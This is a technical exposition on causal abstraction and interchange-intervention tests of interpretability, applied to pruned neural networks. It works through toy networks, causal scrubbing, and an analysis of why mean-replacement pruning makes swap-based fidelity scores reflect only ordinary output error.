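Even in the residual stream, how freely we can rotate the coordinates depends on what else we allow to change. Many language models normalize the stream with RMSNorm, which divides the activations by their overall size and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, or gain. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how any rotation preserves the model's function once neighbouring weights have absorbed the gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, considers the case where the gains stay in place. If the gains distinguish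 every pair of coordinates, as they do in all five public models Sweeney checked, the only rotations or reflections that still preserve the function are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

Reordering and sign flips relabel the coordinates but keep each one intact. Sweeney applied them to four language models and used a gradient-based measure to list the ten coordinates that contributed most to the output before and after. The two lists had no index in common, but all ten coordinates matched once Sweeney translated the indices back. A pruning criterion that chose the same coordinates under new indices would be consistent in the sense that matters here.

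Sweeney proves that reorderings and sign flips are the only rotations that turn every edit of single coordinates into another edit of single coordinates. After any other rotation, removing one old coordinate can mean removing a mixture of many new ones. Whether a set of retained residual-stream coordinates is meaningful therefore depends on whether we count the gains as part of how the network computes its function or as a detail of how someone wrote it down.

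## Agreement under interventions on internal units

The criteria so far mostly compare the two models on ordinary runs. A more direct test is to change matching internal units in both models and check whether the models respond in the same way. The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, allows reduced models that aren't networks. In many experiments, the reduced model is a short algorithm that researchers propose as a description of what a trained network does.

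### Simplifying before or after the intervention

The comparison needs two translation rules. The state map, τ, turns a full state of the original network (the values of all its units) into a state of the reduced model. The intervention map, ω, turns an intervention on the original into an intervention on the reduced model. For a pruned network, τ can simply drop the removed units' values, and ω can leave interventions on the retained units unchanged.

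Let L(i) be the state that the original network reaches under intervention i, and let H(j) be the state that the reduced model reaches under intervention j. The reduced model is an exact abstraction if

τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every intervention i that we allow. On the left, we intervene on the original and then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify the intervention first and then run the reduced model. Feeding in an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables.

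The reduced model that replaces unit 3 of the toy network with 0.4 fails this condition, because setting unit 2 to 2.9 gave logits of 3.0 and 2.9 in the original network but 2.9 and 3.1 in the reduced model.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines this kind of exact match for models that include random variation, so it compares probability distributions, whereas the formula above compares single states. The intervention map must meet two requirements. Every intervention on the reduced model must correspond to at least one on the original, and if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their translations.

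Total cholesterol is an example of a failed abstraction. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can both correspond to the same intervention on the total, but they have opposite effects on the heart. No model that contains only the total can predict both effects. Merging two hidden units into their sum causes the same problem if the units have different outgoing weights.

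Neural network research mostly uses a stricter version, constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). It divides the original model's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the reduced model, plus a group to ignore. Each reduced-model variable has a rule that translates its group's values into its own, and these rules together determine both τ and ω. Beckers and Halpern call this the cleanest notion they study, though they expect weaker ones to suit some applications better. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction.

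Geiger and colleagues prove that any such grouping combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Pruning involves only the first. For example, claiming that four units store whether two shapes are the same involves all three, because it means ignoring the other units, treating the four as one variable, and reducing their many possible activations to "true" and "false".

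### From an exact condition to a score

Few reduced models of real networks will meet the exact condition, so researchers measure how far a model is from meeting it. The usual approach is to average the discrepancy over interventions:

D = E[d(τ(L(i)), H(ω(i)))]

Here d is a distance between two states of the reduced model, and the average is over interventions drawn from a chosen distribution. If d is the sum of squared differences between the logits, the intervention on unit 2 contributes 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

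Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the largest discrepancy instead of the average. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. The original model adds two whole numbers and the reduced model adds only multiples of ten, so the state map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, rounding the sum and adding the rounded numbers both give 30. For 17 + 25, rounding the sum gives 40, but adding the rounded numbers still gives 30. The discrepancy is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average discrepancy is 4.5 and the maximum is 10. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user, since safety may require perfect faithfulness on some inputs.

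Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case that measures how often the two models give the same answer. For each test, the experimenter picks a base input and a source input, runs both models on the base, and sets the matching units in each model to the values they take on the source. If the base and source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA equals the ordinary agreement rate. With other choices of d, the general formula gives KL divergence or differences in logits.

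Interchange interventions are convenient because they don't require writing down the state map for the internal units. If a group of units is supposed to store a variable, its activations on the source input must stand for the variable's value on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations but different values of the variable, the units can't be storing it, and the abstraction doesn't hold.

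### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. Suppose someone claims that the network first computes x + y, stores the result in a certain unit, and then adds z.

We can test the claim with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The stored sum is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. If we copy the source's value into the run on the base, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 if the claim is true. The table shows this swap in two networks that both add perfectly. Network A works as claimed, and network B comes from the paper's appendix.

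| | Hidden units | How it gets the output | Output on (1, 2, 3) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x + y; z | adds both units | 6 | 12 |
| Network B | x + y; x + y + z; z | copies the second unit | 6 | 6 |

The first unit of network B contains x + y. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read information out of activations, would find the sum there with perfect accuracy. But changing that unit has no effect on the output, so network B gives the predicted answer only when the base and the source have the same x + y. If all digits are equally likely, this is true of 6.7% of pairs, so the network's IIA is 6.7% even though its output accuracy is 100%.

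*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with a less extreme failure. The network computes whether two statements a and b are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units have activations 0.45a + 0.05b and 0.05a + 0.5b, and it outputs "true" if these sum to more than 1. The output is correct on all four inputs.

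The claim is that the first unit stores a and the second stores b. Suppose only b is true in the base and only a is true in the source. The second unit is then 0.5 in the base, and the first unit is 0.45 in the source. After we copy the first unit from the source into the base, the output should be "true" under the claim, but the units add up to only 0.95 and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an IIA of 81.25%. The network reaches its threshold only with the two small 0.05 terms, so each unit also stores a little of the other statement.

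One can object that no input puts this network in the state the swap creates. Whether such a failure should count depends on which interventions a fidelity test should include.

### Early evidence from natural language inference

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the test to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used artificial sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not", with correct labels supplied by an algorithm that compares the two sentences word by word, then phrase by phrase, until it determines the relation between the whole sentences.

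BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of language network, were each trained on 500,000 sentence pairs and got more than 99% of them right. On 10,000 test pairs chosen to make generalization as hard as possible, BERT got 88.5% right and the BiLSTM got 46.3%.

The researchers next tested whether the networks worked like the algorithm. For each phrase-level step, they defined a reduced model whose only internal variable was the result of that step, then looked for places in the network that might store the variable. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly and swapped activations between all of them at each candidate place, for a million ordered combinations. They then searched for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the answer the reduced model predicted. At least one swap in the set had to change the predicted answer, since otherwise a place with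 no influence on the output could pass.

For nearly all the steps, the abstraction held on a substantial set of examples for BERT and on much smaller sets for the BiLSTM. For the relation between the objects of the two sentences ("stale bread" and "bread", for example), the best match was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of an adjective. Probes found information about that relation at almost every location tested, but interventions showed that the network used it to produce the answer at only a few of them.

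This study only partly supports the idea that a network can behave well without matching the algorithm's structure. BERT labelled all 1,000 examples correctly, yet the abstraction held only on subsets of them. However, of the two networks, the one with better test accuracy also matched the algorithm better. The researchers could search only a limited number of places, so some failures may mean that the variable was stored elsewhere.

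In a later paper, Geiger, Wu and colleagues report a clearer case. They fine-tuned BERT on the same kind of sentences, with extra examples made by moving verb phrases from one sentence pair to another. The network labelled the evaluation set almost perfectly, but its IIA for the relation between the verb phrases was very low. A second network, trained to agree with the algorithm under interchange interventions, scored close to 100% on both accuracy and IIA. But the researchers tested only the activations above the first sentence's verb, in six of BERT's layers, so the first network may have computed the same relation and stored it above another word.

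### Training for agreement under interchange

Interchange intervention training produced the second network. The network processes a base input with some activations copied from its run on a source input, and training pushes its output towards the algorithm's output after the same swap. The gradients pass back through both runs, so the network learns to compute the copied activations as well as to use them. If the loss reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. The abstraction can also become exact before the loss reaches zero. In the network with statements a and b, a single training step raised IIA from 81.25% to 100% while the loss was still positive.

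In the main image experiment, each input was a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer: 0 to 3 meant the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Certain digits appeared in certain corners only in the test data, never in the training data. The reduced model had one variable for the digit in each corner, and each variable was matched with the corresponding quarter of an early layer of the network.

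| Training method | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Extra images with swapped corners | 99.4 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange, within and between corners | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Interchange, within corners only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |

The standard network had a fairly high IIA on the training data without being trained for it. Geiger and colleagues think this is because its filters process each region of the image locally, which keeps the four digits apart.

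Interchange training worked on the test data only when it included swaps between corners, such as copying the activations for the top-left digit into the top-right position. Such a swap can put a digit where the training images never showed it. Swapping the corners of the images themselves also does this and produced nearly as much improvement, so most of the gain may come from exposure to digits in new positions. The network trained on swaps within corners had the highest IIA on the training data and got almost every test image wrong. High IIA on familiar inputs, like ordinary agreement on them, therefore does not guarantee agreement on unfamiliar ones.

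The benefit also varied by task. When a network had to turn commands into movements on a grid, interchange training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 42% to 66% for new combinations involving size, but only from 6% to 10% for movement sequences of new lengths.

Such training changes the network that the algorithm is supposed to describe, so a high IIA afterwards is no evidence of how the network worked before. The problem disappears if the original network stays fixed and only the reduced model learns. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this approach in distillation, where a small language model learns to imitate a large one. Researchers matched the hidden activations of the two models and added an interchange objective to the usual training. The small model then predicted text better and scored higher on standard language tests.

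*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a more recent method, also leaves the original network unchanged. It produces written explanations for the decisions of classifiers that read images and text together. GPT-2 writes the explanation from the classifier's internal representation of the input. A copy of the classifier's final layers then has to recover the original decision from GPT-2's raw word scores. Training pushes the copy to match the original's outputs, weights, and responses to interchange interventions on a random 20% of its units. In most of the paper's comparisons, adding the weight and interchange objectives to plain imitation improved how well the explainer mimicked the classifier.

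They also offer a proof that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier, assuming training fully succeeds. The proof is about the numbers passed to the copied layers, which could carry information that never appears in the written sentence. It therefore doesn't establish that a reader of the sentence learns the real reason for the decision.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses interchange training to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. According to the paper, results can depend on which parts of the network the researcher assigns to which variables.

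### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. It intervenes only on the original network, and the reduced model determines which activations are interchangeable.

As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the procedure starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the activation passing along each connection with one from a random input. If the connection is relevant under the hypothesis, the random input must be one on which the reduced model's variable has the same value. The procedure repeats this for everything that feeds into each unit, back to the network's input. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

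In the adding example, the hypothesis is that the output depends on a unit storing x + y and a unit storing z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the procedure could take the first unit's activation from (3, 0, 8), where x + y is also 3, and the second's from (7, 5, 3), where z is also 3. Network A still outputs 6. In network B, the output depends on a unit outside the hypothesis, so the procedure takes that unit's activation from a random input. If this input is (4, 5, 6), the output becomes 15 and the hypothesis fails.

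Causal scrubbing treats every path through the network separately, so one unit can pass different values to different later units. This allows combinations of inputs that ordinary interchange interventions can't produce, and can expose errors that those interventions don't reveal. The computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### Where the tests disagree

A third test, local consistency, checks one computational step at a time. It requires an explicit state map, which researchers would usually have to learn. Starting from the activations that feed a unit, one can either compute the unit's activation and then translate it with the map, or translate the inputs first and then compute the reduced model's variable. The test compares the two results and doesn't follow the effects further through the network.

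Each of the three tests accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects, even when the tests are exhaustive. Here are three false or incomplete hypotheses about networks that add their inputs. Network C has two identical hidden units, each equal to x + y + z, and outputs their average.

| Hypothesis | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units of network A store the whole input, and the output is the average of the two totals | rejects | accepts | rejects |
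| The first unit of network B stores x times y, which the output ignores | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| The first unit of network C determines the output by itself | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The hypothesis about network A passes scrubbing because, if both units store the whole input, an activation can only be replaced with one from the same input, which changes nothing. The hypothesis fails the interchange test. Copying the first unit from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should give the average of 15 and 6, which is 10.5, but network A outputs 12. It also fails local consistency, because no state map can recover three numbers from x + y.

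The hypothesis about network B includes a computation that the network doesn't perform. Interchange tests and scrubbing can't detect this error because they compare only final outputs, which don't depend on this unit in either the network or the reduced model. Local consistency fails because it would need a map from x + y to x × y, and none exists, since 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 are equal but 1 × 3 and 2 × 2 are not. An IIA of 100% therefore doesn't prove that a reduced model with several internal variables is an exact abstraction.

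The hypothesis about network C leaves out half the mechanism. The first unit equals the output on any ordinary run, so every step looks consistent with the hypothesis. But if we copy that unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis predicts an output of 15, while the network outputs 10.5.

Rejecting this last hypothesis is debatable. Someone who cares only about ordinary inputs could remove the second unit of network C, add that unit's share of the output to the first unit's, and get the right answer every time. This reduced model fails the interchange test if we match its one unit with only the first unit of the original, but passes if we match it with both units and always change them together. The result therefore depends on the maps as well as on the two models, which raises the question of how freely we may choose the maps.

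Interchange tests are also weaker if they change only one variable at a time, as some early ones did. Suppose a network has five identical units that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network answers "yes" if most of them output "yes". A false hypothesis holds that two units check "at least 5", two check "at most 10", one checks both, and the network answers "yes" if at least four units output "yes". Swapping a single unit never reveals a difference between the network and the hypothesis. But if the base is 7 and the source is 1, swapping both of the "at least 5" units leaves three units that output "yes", so the network still answers "yes" while the hypothesis predicts "no". Newer versions of the test allow several swaps at once.

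The tests can also give different error sizes. If two programs simulate a chaotic system with different numerical precision, each step agrees almost perfectly, but after enough steps the results have little in common. The error is tiny under local consistency, but the two tests that compare final outputs show an almost total failure.

### How many inputs an abstraction covers

An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret because the reduced model could be right about most inputs, or it could be a misleading description that often gives the right answer. Requiring every swap to succeed, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues did within their subsets, avoids this ambiguity, but then a single failed swap excludes an example.

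*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, treats this as a trade-off between IIA and coverage. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then tested several claims about what each layer stores. For each claim, they searched the layer's activations for a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved like the claimed variable.

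Each of the three numbers could be found separately in GPT-2 up to layer 4, but only the total remained by layer 11. Between those layers, the claim that the network had added the first two numbers was more accurate than the same claim about other pairs, perhaps because GPT-2 can't look ahead to the third number while processing the second. The claim was still only partly accurate there, even though the network's answers were always right.

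The claim that the variable is the sum of all three numbers had a perfect IIA at every layer. It predicts only that copying the variable copies the final answer, so it gives no information about the order of the additions. The researchers call this the trivial model and define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs for which it does not use the trivial model.

Their method lets different inputs have different explanations. It first runs the swaps between all pairs of inputs for each candidate explanation. It then looks for the largest set of inputs on which some candidate reaches a required IIA, starting with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often. It assigns that set to the candidate and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It assigns any inputs left at the end to the trivial model.

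In a second task, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not". The task had 64 possible inputs. When the required IIA was 100%, a single explanation covered at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, even the single explanations covered all 64. In the adding task, combinations also covered more inputs than single explanations when the required IIA was 90% or higher.

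Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because a combination offers more explanations for each input. The method also picks the inputs for each explanation using the same swaps that determine its score. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers could state in advance which inputs each explanation applies to, for instance "when the first number is small", and the swaps then confirmed this.

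## What interchange tests show about pruned networks

When the reduced model is a short algorithm, the hard part of an interchange test is finding the units that store its variables. A pruned network may have hundreds of variables, but matching them is easy because every retained unit is also a unit of the original. Asiaee used interchange interventions to test whether pruned networks still respond to internal changes as their originals do. For mean replacement, however, the scores measure only ordinary output error.

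### How the swaps work

Each trial starts with two inputs, a base and a source. For every retained unit, the experimenter tosses a biased coin. With probability p the unit takes the value it has on the source, and otherwise it keeps the value it has on the base:

ã = m · a(source) + (1 − m) · a(base)

Here a is the list of the retained units' activations, m is a list of ones and zeros recording the coin tosses, and the multiplication is unit by unit. The experimenter puts the same mixed values into both models, and each model computes its logits. IIA and KL divergence measure how closely the two models' outputs match.

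The removed units aren't swapped. In the original network they keep their values from the base input, because units in the same layer don't feed one another.

With 256 retained units and p = 0.5, about 128 hold values from one image and the rest hold values from another. Probably no real image would produce such a mixture. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce unrealistic activations like these in most layers. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. If we take the first coordinate from a point on the disc's right edge and the second from a point on its top edge, the mixed point lies 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Mixed points are certain to stay inside the region only if it is a box aligned with the axes.

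Grant and colleagues consider unnatural states harmless if later layers ignore the displacement, but misleading if the states activate pathways that natural inputs never use. In Asiaee's tests, the swapped layer is the last hidden layer, so a strange mixture can't activate any later hidden units. The mixtures still produce unusual logits, which explain much of what follows.

### Results on four networks

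Asiaee pruned the last hidden layer of four kinds of network and tested each reduced model with 2,000 swaps at p = 0.5. The networks were the handwritten-digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers from the earlier experiments, a ResNet-56 trained to sort photographs into 100 classes, and a small network trained on a logical formula. Each cell gives IIA and then KL divergence, averaged over five to ten runs.

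| Network | Units kept | Logit distortion | Variance | Curvature-based constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 384 of 512 | 0.952 / 0.035 | 0.951 / 0.038 | 0.930 / 0.084 |
| Digits | 256 of 512 | 0.782 / 0.578 | 0.776 / 0.609 | 0.732 / 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 | 192 of 256 | 0.858 / 0.082 | 0.850 / 0.087 | 0.720 / 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 256 | 0.675 / 0.431 | 0.666 / 0.447 | 0.582 / 0.730 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 of 256 | 0.483 / 1.034 | 0.456 / 1.077 | 0.455 / 1.185 |
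| ResNet-56 | 48 of 64 | 0.628 / 0.697 | 0.620 / 0.714 | 0.538 / 0.944 |
| ResNet-56 | 32 of 64 | 0.369 / 1.842 | 0.361 / 1.880 | 0.303 / 2.207 |
| ResNet-56 | 16 of 64 | 0.159 / 3.232 | 0.152 / 3.224 | 0.128 / 3.436 |
| Logical formula | 32 of 64 | 0.927 / 0.172 | 0.923 / 0.234 | 0.864 / 0.527 |
| Logical formula | 16 of 64 | 0.814 / 0.806 | 0.827 / 0.790 | 0.752 / 1.234 |

The pruned digit classifier had much higher accuracy than IIA. With half its units removed by logit distortion, it still classified 98.0% of test images correctly. Two classifiers that are each about 98% accurate can disagree on at most about 4% of images, but the reduced model and the original disagreed after 22% of the swaps.

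Choosing units by logit distortion instead of variance made little difference. In the halved digit classifier, it raised IIA by 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.012, so the gain could be zero. It reduced KL divergence by 0.031, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.042, which is very unlikely to be chance. KL can detect smaller differences because it changes with every shift in the probabilities, whereas IIA changes only when an answer flips. These results show no large gain in IIA, although the first version of the paper claimed a higher IIA for logit distortion, "particularly under strong interventions".

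On CIFAR-10, when at least half the units remained, the gap in IIA between the two criteria was also smaller than its variation between runs. Both criteria clearly beat random removal, which scored 0.723, 0.538 and 0.378 at the three sizes. The curvature-based constants did no better than random removal at the largest size, even after Asiaee refitted all the constants jointly to allow for interactions between units.

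ResNet-56 scores low partly because pruning damaged the classifier itself. Before any swap, accuracy was only 53.4% with half the channels kept and 28.4% with a quarter kept. An IIA of 0.159 adds little information beyond these accuracies.

The logical formula is true when exactly one of two statements is true: "x₁ and x₂ are both true" and "x₃ or x₄ is true". The network also receives four irrelevant inputs. Asiaee says this experiment confirms that logit distortion recovers the "ground-truth compositional structure", but the scores can't show that because they compare final answers after swaps of individual units. Unlike Geiger and colleagues' tests, this one doesn't include a search for a group of units that computes "x₁ and x₂".

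Variance also did about as well as logit distortion on this task, and with only two possible answers, even removing 48 units at random left an IIA of 0.710. The near-perfect accuracy is not evidence of generalization, because eight true-or-false inputs have only 256 combinations and the dataset had 4,096 examples, so almost every test example must also have appeared in training.

Comparing scores down a column requires care because the swaps differ in size. With 384 retained units, a swap changes about 192 of them, and with 256 it changes about 128. The larger reduced model is therefore tested with a more drastic intervention on the original network, but it still scores higher because its output error is much smaller.

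### How much output error an answer can survive

The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. Suppose the original network's margin is more than 2ε and each logit in the reduced model is within ε of the original. The top logit can then fall by at most ε and any other logit can rise by at most ε, so the answer can't change.

Asiaee turns this into a lower bound on IIA. A disagreement requires either a margin of 2ε or less, or an error above ε on at least one logit. Let D be the logit distortion under swaps, the average of the summed squared logit errors. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average D can exceed ε² in at most a share D/ε² of trials. Adding the two possibilities gives

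1 − IIA ≤ P(margin ≤ 2ε) + D/ε²

If every margin is at least g, we can let ε approach g/2. The probability of a small margin is then zero, which leaves

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/g²

For example, if g is 4 and D is 0.4, the bound guarantees an IIA of at least 1 − 1.6/16 = 0.9. If D is 4, the bound is 1 − 16/16 = 0, which guarantees nothing. D must be the squared error summed over all the logits, so an average of 0.04 per logit in a ten-class network gives a D of 0.4.

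The bound can be tightened. To change an answer, the errors on two logits must together close a gap of at least g, so their squares sum to at least g²/2. Applying Markov's inequality to that sum gives a lower bound on IIA of 1 − 2D/g², so with g = 4, a D of 4 would still guarantee an IIA of 0.5.

A bigger practical difficulty is that g, the smallest margin over thousands of swaps, is probably close to zero, because a swap can bring two classes almost level. Neither formula then guarantees anything. The version with ε is less affected by a few small margins. If 5% of the swaps leave a margin of 4 or less and D is 0.4, setting ε to 2 limits disagreement to 0.05 + 0.4/4 = 0.15, so IIA is at least 0.85.

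### The swaps leave the error unchanged

For mean replacement just before a linear output layer, we can work out the logit error under a swap exactly. Let W_K hold the outgoing weights of the retained units and W_S those of the removed units, with b for the output biases and c for the list of replacement constants. After a swap, the logits are

original: z = W_K ã + W_S a_S(base) + b

reduced: z′ = W_K ã + W_S c + b

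Subtracting one from the other gives

z′ − z = W_S (c − a_S(base))

The mixed values ã cancel, so the error depends on the base input and the removed units, but not on the source input, p, or which units the coin tosses selected. The error is the same on an ordinary run without a swap.

Every swap changes the logits of both models by exactly the same amount, so by this measure the reduced model responds perfectly to every intervention in the test. The same would be true if someone had picked the removed units at random or replaced them with arbitrary constants.

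IIA still falls because the swaps shrink the margins. In the toy network, setting unit 2 to 2.9 left the replacement error unchanged, but the error was then large enough to flip the class. Swapping in values from a source image of another class can also shrink the margin, because the swapped units then push the output towards one class while the rest still push it towards the other.

This accounts for the gap between 98% accuracy and an IIA of 0.78 in the digit classifier. For each base image, the logit errors were the same with and without the swap. The lower IIA shows that these errors were large enough to change the predicted class when the swap left the original's class logits nearly equal. This is useful to know because accuracy on clear images doesn't reveal it. But someone could compute the same IIA without intervening on the reduced model, by recording its errors on ordinary runs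 and adding them to the original's logits after each swap.

Asiaee writes that interchange tests make the abstraction claim "testable rather than metaphorical". With mean replacement in this layer, a reduced model can fail the test only through an error that existed before the swap. These experiments therefore can't separate fidelity under interventions from output error, and a high IIA here adds no evidence that the reduced model works like the original.

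The same algebra explains much of the ranking in the table. For a given set of removed units, replacing each unit with its mean gives the smallest average squared logit error, and any other constants add a fixed shift to the logits on every input, so it makes sense that the curvature-based constants did worse. Logit distortion's advantage in KL divergence is also expected, because it chooses units by their effect on the logits, and this test can detect only logit error.

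Pruning an earlier layer would make the test more demanding, because the error would then pass through later ReLUs that a swap may have switched on or off. Intervening on units that feed the pruned layer would also make it more demanding, because the removed units would respond in the original network while the constants that replace them in the reduced model would stay fixed.

### Affine replacement responds too much

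With affine replacement the cancellation fails. The reduced model now computes each removed unit from the retained ones, as β + Vã, where β holds the constants and V the fitted weights. The logit error becomes

z′ − z = W_S (β + V a_K(base) − a_S(base)) + W_S V (ã − a_K(base))

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary error, which is small if the fit is good. The part after it is zero unless a swap changes the retained units. Such a swap also changes the reduced model's stand-ins for the removed units, but it doesn't change the removed units themselves in the original network.

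Units in the same layer may vary together because the previous layer drives both, but neither acts on the other, so a correlation between them is not a causal link. Similarly, the readings of two thermometers in the same room predict each other almost perfectly, but warming one thermometer by hand does not change the other's reading.

In the toy network, the rule "0.1 plus 0.2 times unit 2" reproduced unit 3 exactly on the chosen input. Setting unit 2 to 4 reverses the comparison with mean replacement:

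| Version of the toy network | Logits on the ordinary run | Logits with unit 2 set to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0, 2.0 (class 1) | 3.0, 4.0 (class 2) |
| Unit 3 replaced by 0.4 | 2.9, 2.2 (class 1) | 2.9, 4.2 (class 2) |
| Unit 3 replaced by 0.1 + 0.2 × unit 2 | 3.0, 2.0 (class 1) | 3.4, 3.2 (class 1) |

Unit 3 stays at 0.5 throughout in the original network, but the affine rule raises it to 0.9, which is enough to change the answer. A replacement that improves the outputs on ordinary inputs can therefore make the model less faithful under interventions. In this case, the swap test detects a loss of faithfulness that ordinary runs can't.

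Asiaee's data fit this account fairly well. On the digit classifier, with 64 of 512 units kept, Asiaee compared affine replacement with constant replacement over ten runs. When each removed unit depended on 16 retained ones, affine replacement raised accuracy by about 0.06 but also raised the KL divergence under swaps by about 1.2. IIA rose by 0.05, so the affine models' predictions matched the original's more often. Their probabilities were still much further off, perhaps because the errors they did make were larger.

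Regularization adds a penalty that keeps the fitted weights small. With four retained units per removed unit, a stronger penalty cut the increase in KL divergence from 1.23 to 0.81 and left the gain in accuracy at 0.056. The large weights had made the model worse under swaps without improving its ordinary accuracy. The formula predicts this damage because the unwanted response is proportional to V.

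The contrast is sharper on CIFAR-10, where affine replacement with 128 of 256 units kept had an IIA of 0.282, compared with 0.538 for random removal. Asiaee also reports an ordinary accuracy of 86–87% for affine replacement with 128 units, apparently in the same network. If so, the reduced model classified most images correctly but disagreed with the original after about 72% of the swaps.

In the July 2026 study, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee tested a digit classifier of the same design at two swap probabilities. The table gives IIA:

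| Units kept (of 512) | Affine, p = 0.1 | Variance, p = 0.1 | Affine, p = 0.5 | Variance, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.824 | 0.494 | – | – |
| 64 | 0.929 | 0.633 | 0.462 | 0.364 |
| 128 | 0.956 | 0.917 | 0.483 | 0.493 |
| 256 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.559 | 0.689 |
| 384 | 0.989 | 0.997 | – | – |

Every model does better at p = 0.1, since milder swaps leave larger margins. Affine replacement should gain the most, because its unwanted response shrinks too. If all the swapped units push the logits the same way, swapping a tenth of them instead of half makes the unwanted shift a fifth as large and its square one twenty-fifth as large. The logit error from constant replacement doesn't depend on p. Affine replacement's advantage over constants should also be greatest when few units remain, because constants then discard most of what the layer computes about the image.

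Both patterns appear in the table. At p = 0.1, affine replacement is well ahead with 64 units (0.929 against 0.633) and slightly behind with 256. At p = 0.5, its lead with 64 units is smaller, and it is clearly behind with 256 (0.559 against 0.689). The two methods may also have removed different units, so this comparison is less clean than the one between affine replacement and constants.

### Results the algebra does not explain

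Affine replacement nearly destroyed DeiT-Tiny's performance before fine-tuning, even with no swaps, so an unwanted response to swaps can't explain the damage. An affine rule includes the constant as a special case, so a properly fitted one can't have a larger error on its calibration data than the best constant, measured by the criterion it minimizes. The damage must therefore come from some other problem that appears on new images.

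Asiaee suggests that affine rules overfit small calibration sets, and cites the rise in accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3% when the calibration set grew from 500 examples to 10,000. That improvement is small compared with the near-total collapse. The curvature weighting in the fit may also be a cause, since it could give little weight to large errors on inputs where the network is confident.

The choice of retained units to predict from made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Asiaee fitted the affine rules using either the retained units most correlated with each removed unit or randomly chosen ones. The IIA was 0.264 with one choice and 0.266 with the other. If random units were poor predictors, a sensible fit would give them weights near zero, and the reduced model would behave like one that replaces removed units with constants and score much higher. Either nearly all the units in this layer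 predict one another, or the fit assigns large weights for some other reason.

The two versions of Asiaee's paper also report opposite results for affine replacement. The digit results come from the first version, where affine replacement raised IIA by about 0.01 over constants with a quarter of the units kept. In the current version's CIFAR-10 results, it scored 0.217 with a quarter kept, against 0.483 for mean replacement guided by logit distortion. This could be because the balance between a smaller ordinary error and an unwanted response differs between networks, but the methods may have differed too. The first version used an affine rule only where it was estimated to work better than a constant, so some removed units may have been replaced with constants. The current version also mentions a "corrected" procedure for fitting the affine rules, which might have changed the older numbers.

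Even the variance criterion scored differently in two tests that should be nearly the same. With 256 units kept and p = 0.5, its IIA on the digit classifier was 0.776 in the pruning paper and 0.689 in the July study, a larger gap than the sampling error reported there. The July study describes the low-variance units only as "removed." If they were set to zero rather than to their means, that could explain the lower score.

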